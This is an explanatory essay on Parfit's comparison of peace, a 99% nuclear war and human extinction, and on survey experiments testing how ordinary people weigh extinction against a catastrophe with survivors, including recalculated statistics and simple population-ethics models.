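# How ordinary people judge human extinction compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors

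## Parfit's three outcomes and the question they raise

Human extinction means that no human ever lives again, whether because everyone dies or because people can no longer have children. A near-extinction catastrophe kills most people but leaves survivors who might recover. It is much harder to decide how much worse extinction is than to agree that it is worse. The answer affects how hard a society should work against the few dangers that could kill everybody, compared with those that could kill a great many. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, name nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence among the technologies that could cause extinction.

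Many philosophers think extinction would be far worse, because it would end humanity's future as well as the lives of everyone alive at the time. More recently a few psychologists have tried to find out whether ordinary people agree. Both groups work from the same thought experiment, which takes up about a page near the end of a long book on ethics and personal identity. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks his readers to compare three outcomes:

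1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit assumes that the 99% war is worse than peace and that the 100% war is worse still. He is interested in the size of these two steps. Stefan Schubert gave them the names researchers now use in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (2018), a talk on the experiments he ran with Caviola and Faber. The "first difference" is how much worse near-extinction is than no catastrophe, and the "second difference" is how much worse extinction is than near-extinction.

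Most people, Parfit writes, believe that the first difference is greater. He believes that the second is "very much greater".

Parfit's remark about most people is an empirical claim, but he gives no evidence for it and doesn't say why most people would think so. Schubert supplies a reason for him, that people would focus on the individuals who suffer and die. This is a natural reading of Parfit, but it is a second hypothesis. Parfit could be right about what people answer even if they answer that way for some other reason.

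### Parfit's reasons

The argument for the second difference starts from the facts that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, everything that has happened so far may turn out to be a tiny fraction of civilized history. Parfit compares the whole possible history to a day, of which the past would fill a fraction of a second. Five thousand years out of a billion would be about 0.4 seconds. A war that kills everyone would eliminate the rest of that history, which might still happen after a war that kills 99%.

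He then names two groups of people who would accept his conclusion for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness in them, would point to all the happiness that extinction prevents. Parfit cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought the destruction of mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They expect the highest achievements in all of these to lie in future centuries. Parfit's favourite example is ethics without religion. He says many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960, so it has more room to improve than almost anything else.

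So someone could side with Parfit because they care about unfinished science, even if they don't believe that each additional happy person makes the world better.

Both groups must assume that the survivors of the 99% war would have a good chance of rebuilding, and that the long future that followed would be worth having. Parfit says that the past "may" be only a tiny fraction of human history, but in this passage he does not argue that recovery is likely or that the next billion years will be good. A reader who shared his values could still judge the first difference to be greater if they were more pessimistic about recovery or the future after it.

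### Counting deaths and counting the future

People comparing the three outcomes may weigh two considerations. One is the immediate harm, meaning the death and suffering that a catastrophe causes to people alive when it happens. The other is the lost future, meaning the lives, progress and culture that would have existed had humanity survived. Schubert and colleagues point out that both considerations make extinction the worst of the three outcomes, so a simple ranking cannot show which of them a person is relying on. Comparing the sizes of the differences between outcomes can show this, at least in principle, because the two considerations lead to opposite answers about which difference is larger.

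The table shows the deaths at each step, in a population of eight billion, for Parfit's 99% and for the 80% that psychologists later used instead.

| Share killed in near-extinction | Deaths in the first difference | Deaths in the second difference | Future lives needed to make the second difference greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million | more than 7.84 billion |
| 80% | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion | more than 4.8 billion |

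Anyone who counts only deaths must find the first difference greater, by 99 to 1 in Parfit's version and by 4 to 1 in the psychologists'. The last column shows how large the lost future would have to be to reverse that. Call the number of people alive N, the share who die in the near-extinction catastrophe p, and the number of future lives that extinction would prevent F. Assume for the moment that the survivors are certain to recover and that a future life that never happens is as great a loss as a present death. The first difference is then pN, and the second is (1 − p)N + F. The second is greater whenever

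F > (2p − 1)N,

which for eight billion people gives the figures in the table. Neither figure is large. In both versions the future has to contain fewer people than are alive today, and a humanity that lasted even a few more centuries at its present size would pass that mark easily.

The assumption about recovery does a lot of work, however. Let r be the chance that the survivors rebuild and go on to the same long future. Near-extinction now carries a share of the lost future too, namely (1 − r)F, and the condition becomes

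(2r − 1)F > (2p − 1)N.

If the chance of recovery is 60%, Parfit's view that the second difference is greater holds only if the future would contain more than about 39 billion lives. If the chance is 50% or less, no future is large enough, because near-extinction already loses at least half of the future's expected value. This affects how to interpret people's answers, since someone who thinks 80 million scattered survivors would never recover has good reason to call the first difference greater.

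The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives the estimate of F that advocates of Parfit's view often cite. The paper is about existential risk, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, but the estimate also applies to extinction alone. Bostrom takes Parfit's billion years and supposes that the Earth could sustain at least a billion people throughout. That gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, more than a million times the number of people alive now. He considers this figure cautious. If humanity spread through the reachable universe, his lower bound is 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^54 years of subjective experience if most future minds ran on computers.

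These are estimates of how many lives there is room for, not forecasts. Still, only a very heavy discount would make them irrelevant. If humanity had just a one-in-a-million chance of reaching even the smallest of these futures, the expected number of lives would be ten billion, which is still above the 7.84 billion that Parfit's version requires if recovery is certain. Giving each future life a millionth of the weight of a present one has the same effect.

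With numbers like these, the second difference is overwhelmingly greater if unlived lives count at close to full weight and the survivors of a near-extinction catastrophe would probably recover. The numbers matter only if these lives count at all. Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or has yet to exist, and he calls this a simplification that one could relax.

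### Whether unlived lives count

Philosophers discuss that assumption in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist or who they are. Two positions in this field are the most relevant here.

*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, defines the total view as the claim that the better of two outcomes is always the one with the larger sum of well-being. Adding people whose lives are good therefore improves an outcome even if nobody already alive gains anything. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because of the lost future, provided that future would have been good on balance.

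On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the underlying intuition in terms of acts: an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. People whom extinction prevents from being born are neither existing nor future people, so their absence is not a misfortune for anyone.

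A person who holds this view can still think extinction would be horrific, since it would kill eight billion people who want to live. But when she compares the two differences, she counts harms to the living, so the first is almost bound to come out greater. The end of humanity may also be bad for other reasons, such as what it would mean for the hopes and projects of people now alive, and philosophers disagree about how much those reasons add.

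Parfit is not comfortable with either position. He did much to make famous a problem for the person-affecting view. Large social policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so they eventually change which people exist. Suppose a country chooses a risky energy policy, and centuries later it causes a catastrophe that kills many people who would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them, and on a person-affecting view it is hard to say what was wrong with it. Parfit thinks there must be something wrong with it. He also thinks most people falsely assume that such choices harm the people who live later, and he even recommends hiding the problem from those who decide on nuclear energy, because their mistaken belief would make them more likely to choose well.

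The total view implies what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. He wanted a theory, which he called Theory X, that would avoid this conclusion and also explain what is wrong with the risky policy. He admitted that he had not found it.

Parfit makes that admission two pages before the three outcomes. Because he lacked a finished theory of how many people there should be, his confidence about extinction rests on the length of the possible future and on the thought that people with quite different values would all see its loss as enormous. Many philosophers find this persuasive, but they need not think that someone who judges the first difference to be greater has made an error in arithmetic. That answer is right on some serious moral views, and it is right on Parfit's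 own values for anyone who doubts that humanity would recover.

### What surveys had asked before 2019

For more than thirty years, nobody seems to have checked whether Parfit was right about most people. Schubert writes in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the 2019 paper, that authors often cited and discussed the prediction but that no one had tested it. Some research on public attitudes to extinction existed, but it addressed a different question.

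Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, reported a web survey of 572 people from 24 countries, about 45% of whom believed that humankind will become extinct. Much of the survey was about how far ahead people think, and those answers are at least as relevant to Parfit's claim. The word "future" made respondents think of a point 15 years away on average, with a median of 10. Their ability to imagine the future ended at around 15 to 20 years, whereas people have to weigh a billion years to follow Parfit's argument.

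Tonn (2009), in *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, looked more closely at who expects extinction and when. Again, 45% of almost 600 respondents expected it. The two papers' matching sample sizes, methods and results suggest that they draw on the same survey. Many who expected extinction thought it could come within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away. Secular respondents were more likely to expect it than Protestants. Older people and those who felt that humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect it.

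In early 2013, a larger survey, reported by Randle and Eckersley (2015) in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked 2,073 people how likely humanity was to die out within the next hundred years. The respondents came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with quotas to match each country's population by age, sex and region. Overall, 24% put the chance at 50% or more, including 30% in the United States and 19% in Britain. These respondents seem far more alarmed than Tonn's, but the two surveys used different samples and wording, and people who have never considered the matter may choose middling answers on a scale from "no chance" to "certain".

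Randle and Eckersley also asked how people respond to the state of the world. Among those who put the chance of extinction at 50% or higher, 60% agreed that the world's future looks grim and so we must focus on looking after ourselves and those we love, compared with 44% of everyone else. But nearly equal shares of the two groups (77% and 78%) agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future.

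How likely people think extinction is doesn't bear directly on Parfit's prediction, which is about how bad they think it would be. Someone may feel sure, for example, that humanity will be gone in 5,000 years and regard that as no great loss. When Schubert and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2019, they found no studies of how laypeople reason about the badness of human extinction. To test Parfit's claim, researchers had to present his three outcomes to members of the public and ask which step between them was worse.

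## How people compare the two catastrophes when given no prompt

Schubert and colleagues put the question to four groups: British adults, American adults, students at the University of Oxford, and people who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause. Within each group, they randomly assigned some participants to a control condition, in which they read only the three outcomes. The others read altered versions in which, for example, zebras replaced the humans or the future would be very good. The control condition is the one that tests Parfit's prediction, because the prediction is about what people believe before anyone has argued with them.

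### The task and its wording

Participants in the control condition read three descriptions:

- A: no catastrophe happens;
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population;
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of it.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Only those who gave the order the researchers expected (A, B, C) went on to the main question. The researchers then showed them the outcomes again on a new page and asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C.

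The researchers describe participants who chose the difference between B and C as finding extinction "uniquely bad", a phrase the participants never saw. It is easy to misread, because everyone who reached the second page had just ranked extinction as the worst of the three outcomes. Participants who chose the difference between A and B may still think that extinction would be a horror and that governments should spend money to prevent it. In a preliminary study, Schubert and colleagues found that most people do think this. Choosing the difference between A and B means only that a participant thinks the deaths of the first 80% make the bigger difference.

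The researchers changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because they found that people had pleasant associations with "peace" that might distort the comparison. They replaced "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe" because they had no special interest in nuclear war and saw no reason to name a cause. And they lowered the share of people killed in the near-extinction catastrophe from 99% to 80% because, as Schubert explained in his 2018 talk, they wanted participants to believe that humanity would probably recover.

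If these changes made any difference, they probably made the test harder for Parfit's prediction. Parfit's warmer word for the best outcome would have widened the gap between A and B. A nuclear war might leave survivors with a poisoned environment, so readers might doubt that humanity could recover and see near-extinction as almost as bad as extinction. The lower death toll makes recovery more believable and moves some deaths from the first difference to the second. So if most people still find the first difference greater, most would probably have done so with Parfit's own wording. This is an inference, because none of the four groups read his version.

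### What the four groups answered

The table gives the control results. The last column counts everyone who did the ranking, including those who gave an unexpected order and never saw the main question.

| Group | Did the ranking | Gave the expected ranking | Judged extinction uniquely bad | Share of those with the expected ranking | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 257 | 213 | 50 | 23.5% | 19.5% |
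| US public | 164 | 144 | 27 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| Oxford students | 99 | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 24.2% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 31 | 28 | 24 | 85.7% | 77.4% |

As Parfit expected, most people did not judge extinction uniquely bad. Across the two public samples, 77 of the 357 people who answered the main question did (21.6%). That is 18.3% of all 421 who did the ranking, so the share is about a fifth on either count. The difference between the British and American samples is small enough to be due to chance.

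The Oxford students seem more sympathetic to Parfit, but only 65 of them answered, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 49%. Much of their lead over the British public also disappears in the last column, for a reason related to the ranking.

The word "public" also needs some qualification. The British participants came from Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to take part in studies. The researchers recruited 1,301 people, dropped 50 who didn't finish or who failed an attention check, and divided the remaining 1,251 among five versions of the task. These participants' average age was under 37, and only 35% were women. For the American sample, the researchers recruited 994 people and dropped 139, about one in seven. That sample was about as young, and 49% were women.

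The participants were adults who take online studies, and nobody selected them to match the population. A representative of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, commented on the paper by Schubert and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling Prolific samples the best available for this kind of work but probably not representative of either country. However, at least three out of four people in each sample chose the answer that goes against Parfit's view, so the samples would have to be badly unrepresentative on this question to hide a majority who share it.

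### People who gave a different ranking

The filter removed 44 of the 257 British participants (17%), 20 of the 164 Americans (12%), and 34 of the 99 students.

After his 2018 talk, someone asked Schubert about the participants who had failed this step. He replied that online platforms always produce some answers that are hard to understand, and that he wouldn't read too much into them. That is reasonable for the 10% failure rate he had just given, but much less convincing when a third of a group of Oxford students failed. Three outcomes can be ranked in six orders, so a person who clicks at random will choose the expected one a sixth of the time. If random clicking were the only cause of the 34 failures, about 41 of the 99 students would have had to answer that way.

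Only 15 of the 97 students who read the other version, which promised a very good future, gave an unexpected ranking. Random assignment should have spread the careless students evenly over the two versions, and a gap between 34 and 15 would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. So the content of the outcomes seems to have affected how students ranked them. Some may have thought that life for the survivors would be worse than no life at all, and a promise that humanity would recover and flourish would remove that objection. The counts also fit another explanation, that the longer descriptions made it harder to reverse the order by mistake.

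The filter could have changed the main result for the students, but not for the general public. Someone who sincerely ranks extinction as better than near-extinction cannot also think it uniquely bad, so the last column of the table reasonably counts that person among those who don't. Someone who merely misread the instructions, though, might have gone on to agree with Parfit. If every excluded person had agreed with him, the share judging extinction uniquely bad would rise to 37% of the British and 29% of the Americans, still clear minorities, and to 59% of the students.

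### People who put existential risk first

When people are asked to compare two abstract differences, their answers might reflect how they read an odd sentence more than their moral views. Schubert and colleagues ran their fourth group to address this worry. They reasoned that if the task measures a moral judgment that matters outside the survey, people devoted to preventing extinction should answer it differently from everyone else, even without a prompt.

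The researchers looked for people focused on existential risk through social media groups on the subject and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 196 respondents, they kept the 83 who named existential risk as their most important cause, then dropped 12 who failed an attention check. Only 14% of the remaining 71 were women. The control condition had 31 participants. Three of those 31 gave an unexpected ranking, and 24 of the other 28 judged extinction uniquely bad.

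Even with so few people, the contrast with the public is far too large to be due to chance. It shows that the question separates people who hold Parfit's view from people who don't, so the question is not meaningless.

It's less clear that these participants were answering "without a prompt" in the same sense as the public. Many people in effective altruism have met the argument about humanity's long future, and those who have spent years in the movement have had much longer exposure to it than the researchers' written reminders could provide. Some will also have recognised the thought experiment and known which answer their friends would give. When Schubert presented the results at an effective altruism conference, he thanked any audience members who might have taken the test.

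For the same reason, the result doesn't show what causes what. Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. But people might also join the movement out of concern for global poverty, for example, and adopt the judgment later. The researchers selected participants by the cause they named and did not observe what they do with their careers or money. Four of the 28 put existential risk first but still found the first difference greater. Those answers are consistent, since the deaths alone may be reason enough to put it first.

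### The link with reflective thinking

Participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. This was true in both the British and the American samples, and it seems to favour Parfit's side of the argument.

In *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Warren (2019) took this as support for the idea that people tend to find extinction far worse than any other outcome only once they get past their gut feelings. Schubert and colleagues more cautiously call the finding suggestive. Even that may be too strong, because the link is weak. One of the published figures makes it look much stronger than it is.

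The researchers report an "Exp(B)" of 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British sample, and values of 0.21 and 1.2 for the American sample. In a logistic regression, B is the change in the logarithm of the odds for each additional point on the test, and Exp(B), which is e raised to the power B, is the odds ratio. The two values in each pair should therefore be equal. An odds ratio of 0.15 would also mean that more reflective people were much less likely to agree with Parfit, the opposite of what the researchers report.

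The most likely explanation is that 0.15 and 0.21 are mislabeled values of B. The American figure then gives an odds ratio of e^0.21, or about 1.23, which agrees with the printed 1.2. The British figure gives e^0.15, or about 1.16, so the printed 1.6 looks like a misprint for 1.16.

The misprint matters because it implies that the most reflective people would mostly side with Parfit, when the corrected figure implies that most of them still side with the public. In the British control group, 23.5% judged extinction uniquely bad. For someone with that chance of doing so, the corrected odds ratio of 1.16 means that one more correct answer is associated with a chance of about 26%, and three more (the original test has three questions) with about 32%. With the printed ratio of 1.6, three more correct answers would be associated with a chance of about 56%.

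The analysis also pooled all versions of the task, including those that explicitly described the long-term future. Careful readers may have taken in more of that text, in which case the link is weak evidence of what reflective people think when no one has mentioned the future. The researchers also measured people's tendency to reflect rather than getting them to reflect, and people who do well on such puzzles may differ from others in education or ease with numbers. Schubert and colleagues call for more research on the role of cognitive ability.

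### Replications

The American and student studies were both replications of the British one. The researchers registered their plans for the British and American studies in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis that suited the results. They say five supplementary studies also supported the findings, but they discuss these in only one sentence of the article itself.

The original team ran all the known direct replications. The closest study to a follow-up is by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, who share an author with the 2019 team. They surveyed people in the United States and China and again found that most consider extinction bad. But they did not ask people to compare extinction with a near-extinction catastrophe, so their results do not test the finding about the two differences.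 They recommend that future studies compare preventing extinction with preventing other catastrophic risks.

Outside scrutiny has been limited in other ways. The Unjournal considered commissioning an evaluation of the 2019 paper but decided against it after an internal vote. Its representative wondered whether we could learn anything useful from quick, hypothetical choices, and noted that funders who care about impact had paid for the work. Schubert and colleagues list the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism among their sponsors. But it's hard to see how the funders' interest could have produced the control result, since people who want more spent on preventing extinction would presumably have preferred to learn that the public already agreed with them.

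The task takes a few minutes, and the team has put its materials, data and analysis code online, so another group could easily repeat it. A reversal in Britain or the United States would be surprising, because 280 of the 357 people who answered the main question found the first difference greater. Both public samples come from these rich, English-speaking countries, so there is much less evidence about how people elsewhere would answer. Answers depend on how people picture the survivors and their future, so the result could well differ in a country where people picture them differently.

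## What changes the answer: animals, sterility, a reminder and a very good future

The control condition shows which difference most people find greater, but not why. In his 2018 talk, Schubert gave two possible reasons: people may care very strongly about the individuals who suffer and die, or they may care only weakly about the lost future. Either would lead them to choose the first difference, so he and his colleagues wrote four altered versions of the task to find out which reason explained the choice.

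In two versions, the researchers tried to make the immediate harm weigh less by replacing humans with zebras or death with sterility. In the other two, they tried to make the future weigh more by reminding participants of it or describing it as wonderful. Each participant read only one version, so the percentages below compare different people rather than track changes of mind.

| Version | British who judged extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did | British, as a share of everyone asked | Americans, as a share of everyone asked |
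|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Animals | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Sterilization | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Salience | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| Utopia | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Three of the chi-squared statistics that Schubert and colleagues report for the British study do not match their own counts. Recalculating them with the continuity correction that reproduces their other figures gives about 20 for the animals condition (printed as 8.82), 30 for salience (printed as 29.90) and 119 for utopia (printed as 30.30). The conclusions stand because all three recalculated values are larger than the printed ones, and a larger value is stronger evidence that a gap is not due to chance.

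### Zebras instead of humans

In the animals condition, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, and everything else is the same as in the control condition. Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because their extinction would make little difference to people, whereas the loss of all pigs or dogs would. They expected participants to feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead human. But participants might still care a good deal about the zebra species, so the second difference would decline less in importance than the first.

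The share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose by 21 percentage points in Britain and 16 in the United States when the victims were zebras instead of humans. This rules out the explanation that participants in the control group simply picked the bigger number, 80 over 20. The numbers were the same for zebras, so at least some participants must have been responding to who was dying.

The zebra result is weaker evidence that sympathy for the victims was the reason. Conservation campaigns have taught people for decades that losing a species is a special kind of loss, but few people have heard this said about humans. Someone who accepts this might judge zebra extinction uniquely bad regardless of how much they felt for each zebra.

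A Futurism article republished by ScienceAlert, a science news site, exaggerated the result. It said that people find a world without zebras more tragic than a world in which most zebras die, while most people believe the reverse about humans. This confuses how much two outcomes differ with how bad each one is. Everyone who answered the main question, about either species, had already ranked the death of all as the worst outcome. Even for zebras, most people found the first difference greater, including 123 of the 221 British participants and 104 of the 159 Americans.

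### Sterility instead of death

In the sterilization condition, the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. If it affects everyone, humanity ends when the last person now alive dies, and the future is lost just as it is in the control condition. Schubert and colleagues expected participants to focus less on the immediate harm and more of them to judge extinction uniquely bad.

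The share doubled to 46.6% in Britain but rose by only ten points, to 28.8%, in the United States, where the difference from the control condition was not significant (P = 0.059). If the new wording had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time, and the conventional threshold for significance is less than 5%.

Whether this result falls above or below the 0.05 threshold shouldn't matter much, since the same counts give a P of about 0.043 without the continuity correction. Across the two countries combined, 39% judged extinction uniquely bad in the sterilization condition and 22% in the control condition, so the wording almost certainly makes some difference. The effect looks smaller among Americans, but chance could nearly account for that too. Schubert and colleagues do not explain the smaller effect.

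More surprisingly, most people in both countries still found the first difference greater when nobody died. One reason may be that sterility also harms the living. Many people want children, and sterilizing 80% of people would disappoint four times as many as sterilizing the remaining 20%. Schubert said in his talk that there seemed to be much less suffering in this version, but there is still some. The other possible reason is that these participants gave little weight to the future, and making the harm milder wouldn't change that.

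### A reminder of the long-term future

The salience condition presents the same three outcomes for humans as the control condition. Below them is a short reminder to keep the long-term consequences for humanity in mind while ranking them. According to this text, humanity could have a long future if it survives, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, because it could still recover, but it would have no future if it went extinct.

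Schubert said this text added no real information and only highlighted inferences that people could have made themselves. But the mention of recovery may have been new to anyone who had assumed the survivors were doomed. He and his colleagues reasoned that if people choose the first difference partly because they don't think about the future, a reminder should change some of their answers.

The share who judged extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries, to 50.3% in Britain and 39.5% in the United States. In the British sample, 97 people agreed with Parfit and 96 disagreed. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for people like these could be anywhere from about 43% to 57%. For the Americans the range is about 32% to 48%, which puts Parfit's view in the minority.

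People often summarize the research as showing that the public agrees with Parfit once someone reminds them of the future. Warren's article for the British Psychological Society gives that impression. He writes that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad until they have to reflect on what it means in the long term. He then describes the reminder and the very good future together, but gives a figure, more than three-quarters, only for the very good future. A reader could easily conclude that reflection alone persuaded three people in four.

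With the reminder, about half of the British sample and a minority of the American sample took Parfit's view. If the total includes people who gave an unexpected ranking, the shares are 39% in the British sample and 33% in the American. Schubert describes the result accurately in his blog post on the paper, where he says that the reminder moved significantly more people to Parfit's side but claims "a clear majority" only for the version with a very good future.

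### A very good future

In the utopia condition, the researchers rewrote the three outcomes. If there is no catastrophe, humanity lives on for a very long time in a future better than today in every conceivable way, with no wars, crime, depression or sadness. If a catastrophe kills 80% of people, humanity eventually returns to its original size and then enjoys exactly the same future. If it kills 100%, no humans will ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture are gone forever.

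This time most people judged extinction uniquely bad, with 76.7% doing so in Britain and 66.9% in the United States. Counting everyone who did the ranking lowers these shares to 66.5% and 60.0%, which are still majorities. Among the Oxford students who gave the expected ranking, the share was 76.8% (63 of 82), compared with 36.9% in the control condition. The students were closer to Parfit's view than the British public in the control condition, but with this text the two groups gave almost identical answers.

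Reading about the very good future made little difference to the people who put existential risk first. Of the 37 who read the text and gave the expected ranking, 35 (94.6%) judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with 24 of 28 (85.7%) in the control condition. Chance could easily explain that small rise, and there was little room for a larger one. These people may already have been picturing a long and good future without the text.

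Schubert warned his audience that this was "a very strong manipulation" and that a weaker version might persuade fewer people. A representative of The Unjournal, commenting on the paper by Schubert and colleagues, asked whether such a text was a bit like leading the witness, since it offers participants no other reasonable way to look at the matter. The commentator granted that the result shows people are at least not extremely resistant to the argument.

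That seems about right. The text is so one-sided that the majority it produces can't show what the public thinks about the actual future. But a participant who cared only about harm to people alive during the catastrophe would have no reason to answer differently because of a paradise centuries later. If most people held that view firmly, even a description this one-sided should not have swayed so many of them.

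### Why the quality of the future seems to matter separately

Schubert and colleagues also argue that people care about how good the future would be, as well as whether there would be one. The reminder and the utopia text both draw attention to the long-term future, but only the utopia text says that it will be extraordinarily good. Compared with the reminder, the utopia text raised the share by another 26 percentage points in Britain and 27 in the United States, both far more than chance would explain.

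The utopia text differs from the reminder in more than the quality of the future. It also presents recovery as certain rather than just possible, and it mentions the loss of all knowledge and culture. To isolate the effect of quality, the researchers would have needed a version in which humanity certainly recovers and lasts just as long, but in a world no better than today's. None of the five versions described such a future.

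However, their preliminary study of 183 Americans provides some separate evidence for their conclusion. Participants rated how good the future would be if humanity survived and how bad extinction would be. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction (r = 0.51, a fairly strong correlation for two survey questions). People who were optimistic in general also judged it worse, though that link was weaker (r = 0.32). These correlations could arise for other reasons, for example if people who are fond of humanity both expect good things from it and want it to continue. But they fit the results of the experiment, in which the researchers controlled what participants read about the future.

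The same study gives an idea of how good people expect the future to be when nobody describes it to them. On a scale where 1 meant much worse than the present world, 4 about as good and 7 much better, the average answer was 4.48. In his talk, Schubert mentioned an earlier study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. Either way, ordinary expectations fall far short of a world without war or sadness, so the utopia result shows how people would judge extinction if they believed something that most of them probably don't.

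Schubert thought this was good news for people who want to prevent extinction. A deep moral conviction that extinction doesn't matter much would be hard to change, but pessimism about the future is a belief about facts, so evidence might change it. He thought the pessimism was probably mistaken, since the world has arguably been getting better. His argument may be too hopeful. Past progress is some evidence about the next century, but nobody can show people that the next million years will go well.

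### How much immediate harm and neglect explain

Schubert and colleagues conclude that there are two main reasons why people do not find extinction uniquely bad. People feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate harm, and they neglect the long-term consequences. The researchers infer both reasons from which texts changed the answers, and one is better supported than the other.

Comparing the control, salience and utopia conditions, in which the same numbers of humans die, gives an estimate of how much neglect of the future affects people's answers. If everyone who judges extinction uniquely bad after a weaker text would also do so after a stronger one, the British sample divides into four nearly equal parts. About 23% judge extinction uniquely bad without a reminder of the future, another 27% only with a reminder, another 26% only when they read that the future will be wonderful,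 and 23% not even then. For the Americans, the parts are 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%.

"Neglect" describes the second part well, since these people gave a different answer once someone mentioned the future (unless the reminder also nudged them towards a moral premise they didn't hold before). It doesn't fit the third part, who would still find the first difference greater after reading the reminder. They seem to lack confidence that the future will arrive and be good. If some of them only skimmed the reminder, neglect is more common than these figures indicate. Still, in each country, more people kept their answer despite the reminder than changed it because of the reminder.

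A more recent study by Coleman and colleagues bears on the other half of the explanation, that people neglect the future. They gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad and asked how strong each one was. Participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Two of these reasons are about the future. This is compatible with people forgetting about the future when nobody mentions it, because the list itself mentioned it, much as the reminder did.

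When Coleman and colleagues asked participants what they assumed about extinction, most pictured a catastrophe involving a great deal of suffering. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one was bad. So people do have immediate harm in mind when they think about extinction, but it isn't their only reason for objecting to it.

No version of the 2019 task combined the two kinds of change, for example by adding the reminder to the sterilization condition, so we don't know whether their effects would add up. All four changes also moved answers towards Parfit's view. If sympathy for the victims drives the usual answer, a vivid description of their deaths should lower the share who judge extinction uniquely bad to below a fifth. An audience member at the 2018 talk asked about a version that emphasized suffering, and Schubert replied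 that he and his colleagues had not considered it.

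## What the three-outcome question can and cannot measure

A person's answer to the three-outcome question depends on how bad she thinks the deaths would be, how much she minds losing the future, and whether she expects the survivors to recover. Quite different combinations of these views lead to the same answer. Schubert and colleagues don't present the question as a model, but a simple model shows who counts as finding extinction uniquely bad.

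### How much the future has to matter

Let D be the harm of everyone's death. Assume for now that harm is proportional to the number of deaths, so a catastrophe that kills 80% of people does 0.8D of harm. Let F be the extra loss from humanity having no future. In the earlier calculation with Parfit's figures, F was a number of future lives, each worth as much as a present one. Here F is the size of that loss in the respondent's judgment, and it can include unfinished science and lost culture as well as unlived lives.

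If the survivors are certain to recover, the first difference is 0.8D and the second is 0.2D + F. The second is greater only if

F > 0.6D.

With Parfit's 99%, F would have to exceed 0.98D.

Suppose a woman thinks that losing humanity's future would be as bad as the deaths of half the people now alive, or about four billion deaths. She would probably be surprised to hear that she neglects the future. But because her F is only 0.5D, she chooses the first difference, and the researchers count her among the majority who don't find extinction uniquely bad.

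If the outcome with no catastrophe counts as zero harm, the second difference is greater than the first exactly when extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction. For the woman above, extinction is about 1.9 times as bad, and for someone who gives the future no weight, it is 1.25 times as bad. Both would say the first difference is greater, so the question doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't distinguish someone for whom extinction is 2.1 times as bad from someone who accepts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at full weight, for whom it is about 1.6 million times as bad, because both would say the second difference is greater.

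So the clear majority in the utopia condition put the ratio above two, but their answers don't show how far above. The question therefore can't show whether anyone agrees with Parfit's stronger claim that the second difference is "very much greater".

### Doubts about recovery

As the earlier calculation showed, near-extinction costs part of the future too if the survivors may not recover. If q is the chance that they never do, the condition becomes

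(1 − 2q)F > 0.6D.

The table shows how large F has to be for different values of q.

| Chance of no recovery (q) | F needed if 80% die | F needed if 99% die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 0.6D | more than 0.98D |
| 0.1 | more than 0.75D | more than 1.23D |
| 0.25 | more than 1.2D | more than 1.96D |
| 0.4 | more than 3D | more than 4.9D |
| 0.5 or higher | no value is enough | no value is enough |

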